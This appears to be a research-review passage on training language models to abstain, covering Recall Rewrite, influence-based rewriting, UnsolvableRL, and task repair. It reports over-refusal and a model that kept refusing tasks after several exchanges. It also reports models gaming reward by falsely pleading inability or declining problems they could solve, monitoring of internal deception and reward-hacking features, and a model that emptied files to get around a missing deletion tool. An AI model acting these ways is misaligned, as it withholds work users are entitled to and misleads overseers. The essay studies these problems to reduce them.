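In supervised fine-tuning, trainers can change the target responses before training. The best method in *Stick to What You Know*, called Recall Rewrite, splits each target response into separate claims and asks the base model five questions about each factual claim, sampling two answers per question. A claim stays if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the claims that fail this test, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

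The researchers applied this to 3,468 examples from a public set of conversations. Qwen3-4B-Base could recall about 79% of the factual claims. To compare Recall Rewrite with four alternatives, including the unchanged responses, they asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages of supported claims.

| Fine-tuning targets | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
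|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| The base model's own responses | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 |
| Own responses, fact-checked and rewritten | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
| Original, minus claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

Training a model on its own responses did not help, because those responses already contained falsehoods. Recall Rewrite removed the most unsupported claims but also halved the number of supported ones. Dropping improbable claims removed about 2,900 unsupported claims and almost no supported ones, so it may be the better choice where users need as much information as possible.

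On WildHalu, a broader set of 500 subjects, Recall Rewrite avoided about 1,300 unsupported claims but lost about 1,900 supported ones. That is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least roughly one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good.

Wrongful refusals also increased. On three sets of paired answerable and unanswerable questions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 64–79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 44–57% for the model trained on the original responses. But refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled, from 12–24% to 23–47%. In a separate test, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 instructions, mostly requests for creative writing.

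A further experiment supports Schulman's conjecture that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. The researchers built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied how many of the factual claims the base model could recall. The trained model declined 214 of the 500 biographies when all the claims were recallable, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. Interference between new and old facts would not be expected to cause this drop in refusals. However, the result comes from one model, and the responses with no recallable claims also contained fewer claims, averaging 12.6 instead of 16.5.

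### Rewriting a few influential examples

Testing every claim takes a lot of resources. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the training examples that most affect whether a model abstains. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. They then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

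Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with versions of "I don't know" consistently made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and worked better than rewriting random examples. The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, which Luo and colleagues had mainly used to select the examples, and much smaller for questions with missing context. The researchers found no substantial evidence that the models lost precision or general ability.

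They saw a possible drawback when they repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests. After they rewrote examples to encourage refusal, one model's score on XSTest, which they use to detect needless refusals, fell from 0.52 to 0.25. They attribute the drop to over-refusal, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 0.25 when they rewrote the same examples to discourage refusal.

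An influence score also does not prove that the model could not have answered a question. If it could have, replacing the target with "I don't know" teaches the model to refuse when it should answer.

### Adding problems that are provably impossible

Trainers can more easily tell which errors were unavoidable if they make the unsolvable problems themselves. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built 637 training problems, 289 of them unsolvable. To make an unsolvable maze, for example, they blocked a junction that every route passed through, then confirmed by exhaustive search that no route remained. For competition mathematics, they had a language model insert a contradiction and check the result, which is less certain than an exhaustive search.

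Their training method, UnsolvableRL, distinguishes an impossible problem from one that is merely too hard. A correct solution earns 1 point, as does correctly answering "unsolvable". A wrong solution earns 0, and calling a solvable problem unsolvable loses half a point. The model can also reply that a problem is beyond its capabilities, which earns

λ × (τ − share of the group's responses that are right)

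Here λ scales the reward, and τ is a target accuracy that rises during training. The model therefore earns reward for admitting it can't answer when its accuracy is below τ, and loses reward for doing so when its accuracy is above τ.

Peng and colleagues trained four versions of each model for 120 steps to separate the effect of the data from that of the penalty for falsely claiming that a problem is unsolvable. The table shows the percentage of solvable problems solved, then the percentage of unsolvable problems detected.

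| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No unsolvable problems, no penalty | 22.2 / 68.8 | 57.7 / 62.6 |
| Penalty only | 26.5 / 4.2 | 65.2 / 44.4 |
| Unsolvable problems only | 21.6 / 85.0 | 60.6 / 84.8 |
| Both | 24.2 / 74.2 | 62.6 / 81.5 |

When training used the penalty but included no unsolvable problems, answering "unsolvable" could lose points and never earn any, so the smaller model almost stopped doing it. Adding unsolvable problems to the training restored the incentive to report them. The penalty then improved accuracy slightly but somewhat reduced detection of unsolvable problems.

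After 320 training steps with both, Qwen3-4B's success rate on solvable problems rose from 43.4% to 69.4%, and its detection rate on unsolvable ones rose from 38.8% to 87.5%. On new kinds of puzzle, detection rose from 69% to 87% for logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but only from 0% to 16% for sliding-tile puzzles.

### Can a model learn to plead inability?

The main objection to rewarding a model for admitting that it can't solve a problem is that it may learn to say so falsely, or stop trying. Calling a problem impossible takes less work than solving it, and training will reinforce that claim whenever it scores better than an attempt.

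Suppose a model believes that a problem is unsolvable with probability q, and would solve it with probability s if it were solvable. If a false claim loses f points, the average scores are

answering "unsolvable": q − f(1 − q)
attempting a solution: s(1 − q)

Calling a problem unsolvable scores better than attempting it when q, the probability that it is unsolvable, exceeds (s + f)/(1 + s + f). Here s is the model's chance of solving a solvable problem, and f is the penalty for wrongly calling one unsolvable. If s is 10%, the threshold is 9% without a penalty and 37.5% with UnsolvableRL's half-point penalty. With the same half-point penalty, the threshold is 33% for a model that can't solve any of the problems. Since 37% of the mazes in the training set were unsolvable, such a model would score higher by calling every maze unsolvable.

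Qwen3-1.7B may have done something close to this. After training, it solved none of the solvable mazes in the test but correctly labelled 95% of the easy unsolvable ones. It had shown a similar pattern before training, so the reward at least failed to correct it. A harsher penalty is not an easy fix, since raising it from 0.5 to 2 points in short runs with Qwen3-4B increased accuracy on solvable problems by less than one percentage point and reduced detection from 75.8% to 69.4%.

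A model can also learn to claim ignorance instead of using a skill it already has. The highest error penalty that Bottman and Oblomkov tried made a model decline nearly all the grade-school problems, though it could solve most of them. Something similar may occur in leading models. Several people using Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic reported that it called a task too difficult and still refused to continue after several exchanges. The cause is unknown, and rewarding the model for saying it can't do a task is only one possibility.

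Trainers can check a model's claims so that false ones earn less reward. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, a model that says a statement does not follow from the rules must list everything that does. A program then checks that the list is complete and omits the statement. When only valid proofs and valid lists earned reward, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout training. A defendant like Park must similarly produce evidence that he was powerless, but a model cannot prove in this way that it doesn't know a birthday.

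When a model claims plain ignorance, trainers have to compare that claim with its success rate, which refusals can distort. Under UnsolvableRL, if every response in a group refuses, the group's accuracy is zero, so the reward for refusing is at its highest. Separate attempts in which the model has to answer would give a better estimate. Che and colleagues' method provides these automatically, because it makes the model answer every training question and report its confidence.

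Trainers could also raise the error penalty only as accuracy improves. A model that is right 70% of the time should keep answering at penalties up to 2.3, and one that is right 85% of the time at penalties up to 5.7. Bottman and Oblomkov used a similar schedule on two-step puzzles, starting with a high reward and cutting it later. One model stayed 89–99% honest after the cut, whereas models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to 6–48% before recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on logic puzzles, so its value for abstention is still a conjecture.

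### Repairing the task

If the fault lies in the task or its answer key, trainers can fix it without teaching the model to admit anything, but faults are hard to find among many thousands of tasks. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and measured internal features linked to concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity reached the top 1% of a comparison set. An automated system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a story about a distressed character. Researchers then read the most concerning ones.

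One flagged task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and as it did, a feature that Anthropic associates with guilt and shame became active. The workaround solved the task, so trainers could not have found the bug by looking for low scores. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

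Signs of negative emotion in the model sometimes helped Anthropic find and fix badly framed tasks, but they do not prove that a task is broken. They appeared in 3.6% of training environments, mainly when the model failed repeatedly or reasoned in circles, which can also happen on a hard but fair task. Some appeared because the model echoed a distressed user. Anthropic did not use the feature activity as a direct training signal. Penalising it might have taught the model to suppress these signs without fixing the task.

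Trainers who suspect a fault still need an independent way to establish the right answer, as Zhu and Kang did by listing every valid answer before re-checking their labels. If that is impractical, trainers can drop the item and lose only what the model would have learned from it.

The table matches each source of unavoidable error with the remedy that has the best support so far.

| Source of error | Remedy | Known cost |
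|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Remove facts the model can't recall from fine-tuning targets, and use "I don't know" where too little remains | Fewer true claims; about twice as many wrongful refusals on three tests |
| Chance outcomes | Keep the penalty, but apply a proper scoring rule to stated probabilities and omit group normalisation | Calibration carries over only partly to new tasks |
| Wrong labels | Correct the answer key, or drop the item | Expert checking, or a smaller training set |
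| Impossible or underspecified tasks | Repair accidental faults; mix deliberately impossible tasks with solvable ones and reward correct reports | Up to 7 points of accuracy in one model trained with 10% impossible problems; uneven transfer to new kinds of task |
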